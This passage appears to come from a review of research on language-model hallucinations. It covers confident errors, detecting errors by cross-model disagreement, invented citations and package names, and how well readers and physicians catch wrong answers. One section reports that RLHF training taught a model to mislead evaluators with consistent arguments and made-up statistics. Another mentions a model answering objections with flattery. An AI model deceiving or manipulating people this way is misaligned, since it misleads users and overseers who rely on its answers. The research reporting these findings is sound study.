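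In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty on questions it can answer correctly, rather than errors it learned from its training text, such as popular misconceptions, about which one might expect it to be most consistent. They selected questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (a set of Google searches) that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then placed the questions in two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are taking a difficult test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes.

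The researchers used three measures of the model's certainty about the answers that became wrong in the new setting: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. By these thresholds, between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers counted as certain.

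The high-certainty errors could be noise, since any threshold will misplace some answers if the two groups overlap. To check, the researchers compared these errors across the two settings. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by first-token probability, 27% of the questions that produced a high-certainty error in either setting did so in both. For random samples of the model's errors, the overlap was under 4%. The high-certainty errors are therefore tied to particular questions. Part of the overlap may arise because the model answers some questions confidently whether or not it is right.

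Training models to follow instructions raised the probabilities they gave to their wrong answers. In the basic version of Mistral, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what the public uses, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

*HACK*, a follow-up by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), put the share of high-certainty errors at 9% to 43%. They also altered the models' activations during generation to steer the models towards correct answers. This removed up to 22% of the errors on questions that a model could otherwise answer, but less than 8% of those on questions it couldn't. For some of the errors on questions it could otherwise answer, the model evidently still had the right answer available internally, which helps to explain how a probe can detect errors when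 the answers show no sign of uncertainty.

These errors are what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, because the model answers a plain version of the question correctly. Semantic entropy can still be low, since the model repeats its mistake as long as the setting stays the same. Repeating the question may therefore only reproduce the error. A better check is to reword the question and remove any background story, ideally in a new conversation.

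### Asking a different model

Comparing a model's answer with those of other models can also catch a repeated error. Models that learned the correct fact will disagree with the error, and models that are also guessing will probably guess differently. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score with two parts. The first is the variation among a model's own answers, calculated as 1 minus their average similarity. The second is the additional disagreement with a set of comparison models.

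Adding a model's own variation to its additional disagreement with the comparison models always gives its average disagreement with them, because its own variation cancels out. Suppose its answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to those of the comparison models. If it gives the same answer every time, its own variation is 0 and the additional disagreement is 0.7. If its answers have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another, the two parts are 0.2 and 0.5. The total is 0.7 in both cases.

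The researchers tested the score on ten tasks with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used two answers from each model and compared the result with the variation among ten answers from a single model, so both methods used ten answers. Disagreement between models predicted errors better on average in every task. The largest gains in AUROC were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA (conversational questions) and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. Repeating a question to one model fails to reveal errors when its answers barely vary, but even among the 5% of answers with the least variation, wrong ones showed clearly more disagreement with other models than right ones did.

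The gains were smaller for two commercial models answering SimpleQA questions. Comparing models raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both starting values are well below the AUROC of about 0.77 that corresponds to Kalai and colleagues' results for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered each question in the same set twice. Gemini is a newer model, but the way of comparing answers may matter as much. Hamidieh and colleagues use a numerical score for similarity of meaning, which can be high for two sentences that differ only in a date.

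Disagreement is a poor sign of error when a question has many good answers. For example, two accurate summaries of an article may have little in common. The comparison between models added least on tasks where correct answers can take different forms. Disagreement works best as a sign of error on questions with one short correct answer, such as a name or a date.

Agreement between models can also mislead, because models trained on much the same text can learn the same mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues found that comparing models brought only a limited gain on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. After they discarded the most doubtful 20% of answers, 73% of the rest were right when doubt was measured by disagreement between models, and 75% when it was measured by variation among one model's own answers to the same question. They attribute the limited gain to the variety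 of acceptable answers, but shared misconceptions would have the same effect.

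## Do invented references and package names look different from real ones?

Comparing repeated answers is useful when there is nothing to check an answer against, but someone can look up a scientific paper, court ruling or software package to see whether it exists. Invented ones look much like real ones, with plausible titles, real journals and ordinary formatting. The differences are clearer when a model has to give further details about the item, or when someone checks whether the parts of a reference belong together.

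### A cleaner comparison, with its own labelling errors

If a model lists ten references and three don't exist, it wrote the real and invented ones for the same request and in the same format. The errors occur naturally, and nobody has to decide whether a paragraph is partly true. This avoids most of the problems with HaluEval. But the two groups still differ in that the real references are probably better known on average, because models remember well-known works best.

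Labelling is still difficult because an item that a search doesn't find may exist. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked 17,842 papers from language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Their program flagged 2,950 for citing at least one title it could not find in databases. They checked these by hand and confirmed an invented reference in only 295. Many of the other flags came from errors in reading the PDF files.

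Real software packages can also be mistaken for invented ones. Programmers download packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package's name in the registry can differ from its name in code. For example, the image-processing package Pillow appears in programs as "PIL". *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, by Churilov (2026), at first counted many such names as invented. Correcting this and other mistakes lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), wrongly counting Python's built-in modules as invented raised the average rate for eight mostly small models from 24.7% to 32.3%.

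Researchers also disagree about how to classify references that cite real works with wrong details. One reference in a paper at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, omits two of a real paper's authors, adds someone who didn't write it and gives the wrong conference. Sakai and colleagues count a reference as invented if at least two key details are wrong, so this one would qualify. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, count a work as real if its title and authors match or nearly match, so they might have classed this one as real but inaccurate.

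### Titles, journals and formatting

Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 cited works. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its 222 citations, and GPT-4 18% of its 414. These rates are out of date, but the comparison of real and invented citations is still informative.

Every cited work was at least broadly relevant to its topic. Real and invented citations had the same kinds of formatting errors, mostly capitalisation mistakes in titles. Of the citations to invented articles, 98% named a real journal, so recognising the journal is almost no help in judging whether an article exists.

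The type of work was a better clue. GPT-4 invented 70% of the 23 book chapters it cited but only 8% of the 126 books. Links were a clue in GPT-3.5's citations but not in GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 added links to 18% of its invented citations (about 22) and 5% of its real ones (about five), while GPT-4 added them to 8% of each.

Wrong numbers are also weak evidence of invention, because citations to real works often contain them. Of the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had a substantive error, most often in the year, volume or page numbers. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o wrote reviews of research on mental disorders. It gave the wrong DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, for 36.2% of the real journal articles it cited, and the wrong list of authors in 14.9% of its citations to real works.

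### Asking who wrote it

If a title looks plausible, one can ask the model for more information about it. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) borrowed this idea from detectives, who question witnesses separately and compare their accounts.

Researchers asked six models for five existing references on each of 200 computing topics, or 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for its exact words found nothing. Four computer scientists checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with the search on at least 99. The share of invented titles ranged from 46.8% for GPT-4 to 76.7% for a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

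The researchers then asked each model, in three separate conversations, who had written each work, and had the same model rate how much the author lists overlapped. For GPT-4, the average overlap separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.878. Asking ten times whether the work exists and counting the "yes" answers did about as well (0.887 with the best wording). For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking who wrote the work worked better than asking whether it exists. Neither method was effective for the smaller Llama 2 models.

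The method fails when an invented title suggests a particular author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. Asked three times who wrote it, the model each time named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*. Many other invented titles also combined parts of real ones, and some were titles of surveys that one would expect to exist, such as "A survey on X".

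Real works can also fail the test if the model has learned a title but not who wrote it. The test therefore measures what the model can recall about a work, which is related to, but different from, whether the work exists. An obscure real paper may score lower than an invented book that sounds like a classic.

### Famous authors

The names in a reference could also suggest that it is invented. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated how many were invented without labelling each one. Even before language models came into wide use, some references matched no known work, usually because of formatting problems or gaps in databases. The researchers used that earlier rate as a baseline and treated the later excess as invented. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932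 invented references in 2025, based on projecting trends up to August over the rest of the year.

Authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match an existing author profile. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. Invented references also tended to list fewer authors.

Invented references may lean towards prominent authors partly because models favour such authors in general. Zhao and colleagues found the same leaning among the real references in papers that also contained invented ones. If a model suggested many of these real references, a famous name may indicate that a model chose the reference, whether or not the work exists. Well-known names are in any case no reason to trust a reference.

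Even a much stronger sign would be hard to use, because invented references are rare. In August 2025, they accounted for an estimated 0.39% of references in papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before formal publication. At that rate, if a sign appeared in 90% of invented references and 5% of real ones, 93% of the references with the sign would be real.

### Package names that don't exist

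Package names are short, so they contain even less that could look wrong. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. The models produced 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist in the registries. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%.

Most of the invented Python package names were not simple misspellings of real ones. The researchers counted how many characters one would have to add, remove or change to turn each invented name into the nearest real one. Only 13.4% were one or two changes away, and 48.6% needed at least six. Of the invented Python names, 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages.

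Closeness to a real name is also hard to interpret. Churilov ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found 104 invented names that all five had produced. Of these, 54 were one change away from a real package and 81 were within two. But PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, and Churilov concludes that being within two changes "says little" because the registries are so crowded. Real names can also be close to each other, so testing whether spelling separates invented names from real ones would require measuring the distance from each real name to the nearest other real name.

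Repetition is not a reliable sign that a package name is real either, because models often repeat invented names. Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%. The experiment didn't measure how often real names recur, so it can't show how well repetition separates them from invented ones.

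Real and invented names do differ when compared across models. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one model, whereas real names were spread more evenly across models. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that names that appeared in hundreds of samples of model-written code were never invented. A rare name is therefore a warning sign, although real packages can be rare too.

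Agreement between models is weaker evidence that a package exists than one would expect from the 81% figure. Churilov's 104 shared names are 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they account for 42% of the times the five models used an invented name. The models may have learned the same mistakes from tutorials that refer to a package by an informal name, or they may have applied the same naming conventions where they don't hold.

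Some models can recognise many invented names without looking them up. Spracklen and colleagues gave models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. GPT-4 Turbo identified its own inventions with precision and recall of 0.89, while CodeLlama classified most names as valid. As with the question about authors, success probably depends on information the model has retained about real packages, which a reader can't get from the name.

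Finding a package by name doesn't prove that it is the one the programmer needs, because anyone can register a package under an invented name and put harmful code in it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, and at least one of these packages contained malware.

### Borrowed identifiers and invented rulings

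Many invented references include a working identifier that belongs to something else. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 invented citations from 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, had found them by searching the web and academic databases. Ansari classed 66 as entirely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and invented details. Ansari gave 33 of the 100 a main or secondary label for having a valid identifier that leads to a different work. Two of the 100 were visibly unfinished, and one of these listed its first author as "Firstname Lastname".

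Ansari's method required a main and a secondary category of failure for every citation, so the study's critical finding, that all 100 citations combined several kinds of failure, was the only possible result. The study also didn't compare these citations with real references from the same papers. GPT-4o often gave wrong DOIs for real articles, so a wrong identifier alone doesn't show that a work is invented.

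At least one of the invented references may have come from a real paper. A reference to a nonexistent 2022 computer vision paper had already appeared in an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. Ansari suggests that a model learned the reference from that version. Asking a model repeatedly might not expose such an error, because the model could have learned the title and the authors together.

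Other audits also found that invented references are a small but growing problem. Sakai and colleagues found them in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers. Most of the suspicious-looking references were real works with mismatched details or ordinary mistakes.

Invented references also appear in court filings. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for citing rulings that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that by November 2026, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-invented material. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) cites a count of at least 25 cases there in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems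 with AI tools. In one, a dispute between two oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge.

These counts cover only the problems that someone noticed, and they include no comparison of invented rulings with real ones. But they show that invented rulings can look convincing enough for lawyers to submit them.

### Newer models and web search

Newer models still invent references, but they now more often get details of real ones wrong. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked 2,736 references that the model gave in answers about orthopaedic surgery. The model had invented 195 of them (7.1%), but fewer than half of all the references were entirely correct. At least 43% were therefore real works with a wrong or missing detail, six times as many as were invented.

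A model that can search the web can still give web addresses that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of invented addresses at 3% to 13% for commercial models and for agents that search the web and write long reports.

A real page may also fail to support the claim that cites it. The same paper reports an earlier test in which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations by OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% by Claude with search. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), which tested 14 models on research tasks, found that factual accuracy was harder for models than providing working links or relevant sources. Someone has to read the source to detect this kind of error, because looking up the reference only confirms that it exists.

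### Checking one reference

One of Ansari's examples is a 2021 paper called "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL: A single transformer for all tasks". The reference names five authors, including the AI researchers Rishi Bommasani and Dan Hendrycks, and gives an arXiv identifier. The table shows how a reader might check the reference.

| Step | Result | What the step judges |
|---|---|---|
| Read the title | It fits the field | Appearance |
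| Look at the authors | Some are well known | Appearance |
| Look at the format | It is normal for a preprint | Appearance |
| Click the identifier | A real paper opens | Existence of some paper, not necessarily this one |
| Compare that paper with the reference | The title and all the authors are different | Whether the identifier belongs to this reference |
| Search for the exact title and authors | GPTZero could not verify the reference | Existence of the cited paper |

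The first four steps all suggest that the reference is real, and a hurried reader could stop there. The fifth shows that something is wrong, but the paper could still exist under another identifier. Only the search can check for that, and it should cover the authors' publication lists as well as academic databases.

Search results can also mislead, because Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication, so it is safer to look for the paper itself or the publisher's page for it.

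The same search does find a real paper from the title of the NeurIPS reference with the wrong authors and conference. The reader can then correct those details and check whether the paper supports the claim.

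## Can human readers tell false answers from true ones?

People can look up a reference to check whether it exists, but they often judge an answer from its text alone. In experiments, they told true answers from false ones this way only slightly better than chance. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra words did not make their judgments more accurate. Physicians who received wrong advice from a model often followed it, particularly when a source seemed to support the advice.

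### Readers' confidence and the model's own

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, and 58% of those named poor content quality as the main sign. A survey like this covers only the errors people noticed. To find out how many they miss, researchers have to show them a mix of right and wrong answers.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could tell models' correct answers from incorrect ones. In the first experiment, 122 of them each read 40 answers with the model's usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia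 questions.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which the participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, it was P(True), the model's probability that its answer was true. The table gives the AUROC for each, which measures how well it separated right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
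|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version), trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers rated the right answer as more likely to be correct than the wrong one in about 60 of 100 pairs, while the model's confidence was higher for the right answer in about 75. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews similar measurements and finds that most fall between 0.70 and 0.85, so the 0.75 for these models is typical. The models' probabilities therefore helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the explanations conveyed little of that information to readers.

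Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their estimates were off by about 29 percentage points on average. This may be partly because the researchers picked questions spread about evenly across all levels of model confidence. The models were therefore right only 50% to 63% of the time, and a reader who expected their usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The lower accuracy does not bias the AUROCs in this way.

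Readers who thought they knew a subject well were not clearly better at judging answers about it. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their AUROC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others.

People can do much better on a narrower task. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 participants judged whether words were hallucinated and were right 84% of the time. Someone reading an ordinary answer must first work out which part to doubt.

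### Longer explanations and added doubt

In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models explain each answer in nine ways, combining three levels of stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest versions gave only the answer and the stated confidence, in about nine words. The other 179 participants each saw one version of any given question.

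Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The model had chosen its answer before it wrote the explanation, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more accurate. Longer explanations also did not help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Readers' average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured the hypothesis of no difference.

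Both scores are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the stated confidence was uninformative. Each answer appeared with "I am sure" about as often as with "I am not sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence, but the phrases still strongly influenced readers.

The researchers then estimated the effect of accurate phrases by keeping only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. For all three models, these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than ratings of the ordinary explanations did. Readers' confidence also came closer to the models' accuracy, though it was generally further off than the models' own confidence. But the researchers selected these ratings from existing ones, and no participant used a system that expressed doubt consistently. With practice, people might learn to rely on such phrases or stop noticing them.

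Readers may recognise that an answer is doubtful without being able to find a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants read the model's answer before choosing their own, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Accurate phrases did not improve their choices, because most participants knew too little about the subjects to correct the model.

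### An experiment on length and planted errors

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) also studied length, with 24 people who worked in fields such as finance, consulting and healthcare. The participants judged GPT-5's answers to 15 problems adapted from the Watson–Glaser test, which many employers use to assess critical thinking. In one problem, GPT-5 had to decide whether a statement that free speech is an important right in modern society assumes that free speech has not always been an important part of democracy.

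Each answer contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight of the 15 answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis unchanged. The answers were 42 to 150 words long, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals.

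| Model's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

A participant who accepted every answer would score 100% on the right ones and 0% on the wrong ones, so neither row alone shows how well participants told them apart. For yes-or-no judgements, the average of the two rows is the AUROC, which is about 0.48 for short answers, 0.68 for medium ones and 0.55 for long ones. Participants accepted short wrong answers (75%) slightly more often than short right ones (72%). Across the three lengths, the AUROC averages 0.57, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found.

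Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot" for catching errors, but the evidence is weak. They split only seven wrong answers into three length groups, so a single obvious error among the medium answers could account for most of that group's advantage. They also did not show readers answers of different lengths to the same problem, so the medium answers may have belonged to easier problems. The difference between medium and long answers is small enough to be chance.

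The planted errors also differ from natural ones. Only the conclusion was wrong, so it contradicted the analysis above it, and one participant noticed "a switch at the end". Li and colleagues found that the reasoning usually stays coherent when models make their own mistakes. Readers who overlook a plain contradiction are likely to have even more trouble with an error that the surrounding text supports.

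### Does length mislead readers?

If false answers tend to be longer, length misleads readers who trust longer answers. Suppose the false answer is longer in two of every three pairs, roughly as in the tests of two small models in *The Illusion of Progress*. Someone who always trusted the longer answer would then pick the false one two times out of three, compared with half the time if they guessed at random.

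Several tests of natural errors support the first half of this argument, although refusals, harder questions and more claims explain some of the difference in length. The main evidence for the second half is Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, which is good evidence because it changed the length of the explanation while keeping the answer the same. The Watson–Glaser experiment does not confirm the second half. When right and wrong answers are weighted equally, its participants accepted about 74% of the short answers, 63% of the medium ones and 74% of the long ones.

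The two halves of this argument also concern different kinds of length. The long explanations that readers trusted gave reasons for an answer, whereas much of the evidence that false answers are longer comes from trivia questions, where the extra length may be a few words of padding around a name. Readers may find such padding evasive. To test the whole argument, researchers would have to show people a model's own right and wrong answers at their natural lengths, and then at equal lengths. No published experiment appears to have done this.

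### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's outputs, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. The language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If people prefer detailed, confident explanations, the language model may learn to write them whether or not its answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason ordinary explanations are too convincing.

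Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In the first, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five paid evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the story, but at about 5,000 tokens it was too long to read in that time. In the second task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program written by another small model was correct, and could run their own tests.

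The table shows how often evaluators judged a wrong output to be correct. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the increase.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
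| Programming, passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval of all outputs, right and wrong, rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely improved. With the reward model built for the story task, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than guessing.

Before training, the story model sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model's faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

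However, flaws in the training may have caused much of this effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the language model received only a short opening part of each story during training. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but could not check it. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

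They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not test human evaluators again, so Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that people can find a model's errors far more convincing after training. Those measurements support a narrower claim than the paper's title, because the training rewarded persuasion and made it nearly impossible to learn the right answers. Ordinary training may cause a weaker version of this problem whenever raters can't check the facts, but the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be.

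### Wrong advice to physicians

Most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments lacked specialist knowledge. Physicians have such knowledge, but a model's errors still affect their decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on AI. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

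Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered recommendations with the planted errors scored 73.3%. These averages cover all six cases, so the drop on the three affected cases was probably about twice as large. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, and the drop would have been larger if all of them had.

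Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions, at least in radiology. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The system suggested categories without written explanations, so the experiment did not test the effect of fluent text.

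### Citations as a reason to believe

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied natural errors. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they then saw a language model's answer and the textbook or guideline passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Overall, the model's help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

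In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. When physicians saw no support for the model's answer in the cited passages, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one passage supported the model's answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

The citations may have changed the physicians' minds. But the physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. The numbers are also small.

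Relying on the citations was reasonable in general. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.70, higher than the 0.59 to 0.60 for general readers with ordinary explanations, although the people and questions were different. Readers who rely on citations will still go wrong when a false answer comes with a relevant-looking source.

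Many experts do not check sources unless someone asks them to. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten domain experts set out to check the citations in a model's answers. The others came across wrong ones by accident. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes legal judgments that language models wrote for a Polish professional exam. Some cited laws that do not exist, but the polished wording at first made the judgments seem legally valid even to the expert jury.

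### Invented quotations in print

In two cases from 2026, professionals missed errors in their own published work. Axios reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier in the year, the AI reporter Benj Edwards lost his job for publishing AI-invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent. Both works were about AI, so knowing that models invent things was evidently not enough to catch the errors.

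Readers can't easily spot an invented quotation, because it only has to sound like something the person might say, and checking it requires a recording, a document or the speaker. The two cases do not show how often writers miss invented quotations, because the ones they catch never appear in print.

### Warnings from other models

Challenging a model may not help a reader who doubts its answer. Axios describes a Harvard study in which professionals at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose a model's mistakes. The more they objected, the more the model used flattery and other persuasive techniques.

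Warnings based on other models' ratings seem more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a numerical score and traffic light based on the average rating from three other models. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two additions separately, but only the case-by-case ratings could have shown physicians which recommendations to doubt.

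## What text that may be false can be used for

False answers are hard to catch because they resemble true ones, but for some purposes that resemblance is useful. For example, a search engine can use an invented answer to find real documents. Sui and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that false text is valuable because people use stories to make sense of the world, though they did not test this on readers. In studies that measured how useful possibly false text is, text closer to the truth generally worked better.

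### The argument from storytelling

Sui and colleagues' own measurements show at most that replies labelled as hallucinations are somewhat more story-like on average. Everything they write about benefits to people comes from earlier research, mainly in three areas:

- *Communication.* The theorist Walter Fisher argued that people judge a message largely as a story, by whether it is consistent and whether it fits what they already know. Other researchers have found that stories tend to persuade better than structured arguments, particularly about health.
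- *Thought.* Some narrative theorists hold that people refine their understanding of the real world by imagining alternative ones.
- *Medicine.* Telling the story of an illness can give patients a sense of control, and hearing it can help doctors to see the whole person.

Sui and colleagues infer from this that story-like false replies probably offer similar benefits. They also warn that eliminating such replies could remove abilities central to communication.

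The inference is weak because this research is about whether stories help, not whether false stories help more than true ones. A patient's account of an illness may help because it describes the patient's own life, and a detail that a model invents about a treatment does not. Persuasiveness benefits readers only if the message is right. If Fisher is correct, a falsehood that fits a reader's existing beliefs will be especially convincing, which is a reason for more caution.

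Sui and colleagues also list possible practical uses, including protein design, creative writing and legal analogies. But a proposed protein is a design that a laboratory can test, and a line in a novel isn't presented as fact. They cite a study of summaries in which some unsupported additions were accurate. These are good reasons not to treat all unsupported text as a defect, but none is evidence that a factual error is useful.

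### Filling gaps in historical records

The follow-up paper *Critical Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2025) suggests that language models could draft possible versions of events missing from archives, for scholars to assess. It builds on the work of Saidiya Hartman in African American studies. Hartman writes speculative stories about people whom archives leave out, such as enslaved women, while staying within the surviving evidence. Language models are proposed as an aid because this work requires close reading of very large archives.

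To test this, they created gaps whose contents they already knew:

1. *Choose unfamiliar documents.* They started with 20,686 documents of Black writing and thought, some of which had never circulated widely. They searched the public training data of OLMo-2, a family of open models, for every sentence and discarded any document with 100 or more matches.
2. *Choose little-known people.* They looked for names that were rare in both the collection and the training data, and kept 156 people.
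3. *Build timelines.* OpenAI's o3 turned the documents about each person into a dated list of one-sentence events, typically about six. Three specialists checked 30 of these timelines and judged 98.3% of the event summaries correct.
4. *Hide an event.* A model received a timeline with one event missing and its date still visible, and had to write the missing sentence.
5. *Compare the answer with the real event.* Another program measured how similar the two storylines were. An answer counted as correct if the similarity passed a threshold, which the researchers had chosen to match a history student's judgements.

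The student had instructions to accept answers that captured the gist of an event, so a "correct" answer could still contain wrong details.

The researchers tried a basic prompt and six additions to it, most of them meant to encourage invention or creativity. The table shows the results for the basic prompt and four of the additions, with averages calculated from the published scores of 18 models.

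| Prompt | Average of 18 models | GPT-5-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for the missing event | 40.4% | 51.0% |
| With a definition of confabulation | 40.7% | 53.3% |
| With a reference to a document the model did not receive | 42.0% | 56.0% |
| With the role of a creative historian and storyteller | 41.8% | 57.3% |
| With an instruction to be plausible but wrong | 24.1% | 35.9% |

GPT-5-chat was the best model overall, scoring up to 59.7% with the storyteller prompt and a hint about the type of event. Most models stayed below 50%.

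### What the reconstruction scores measure

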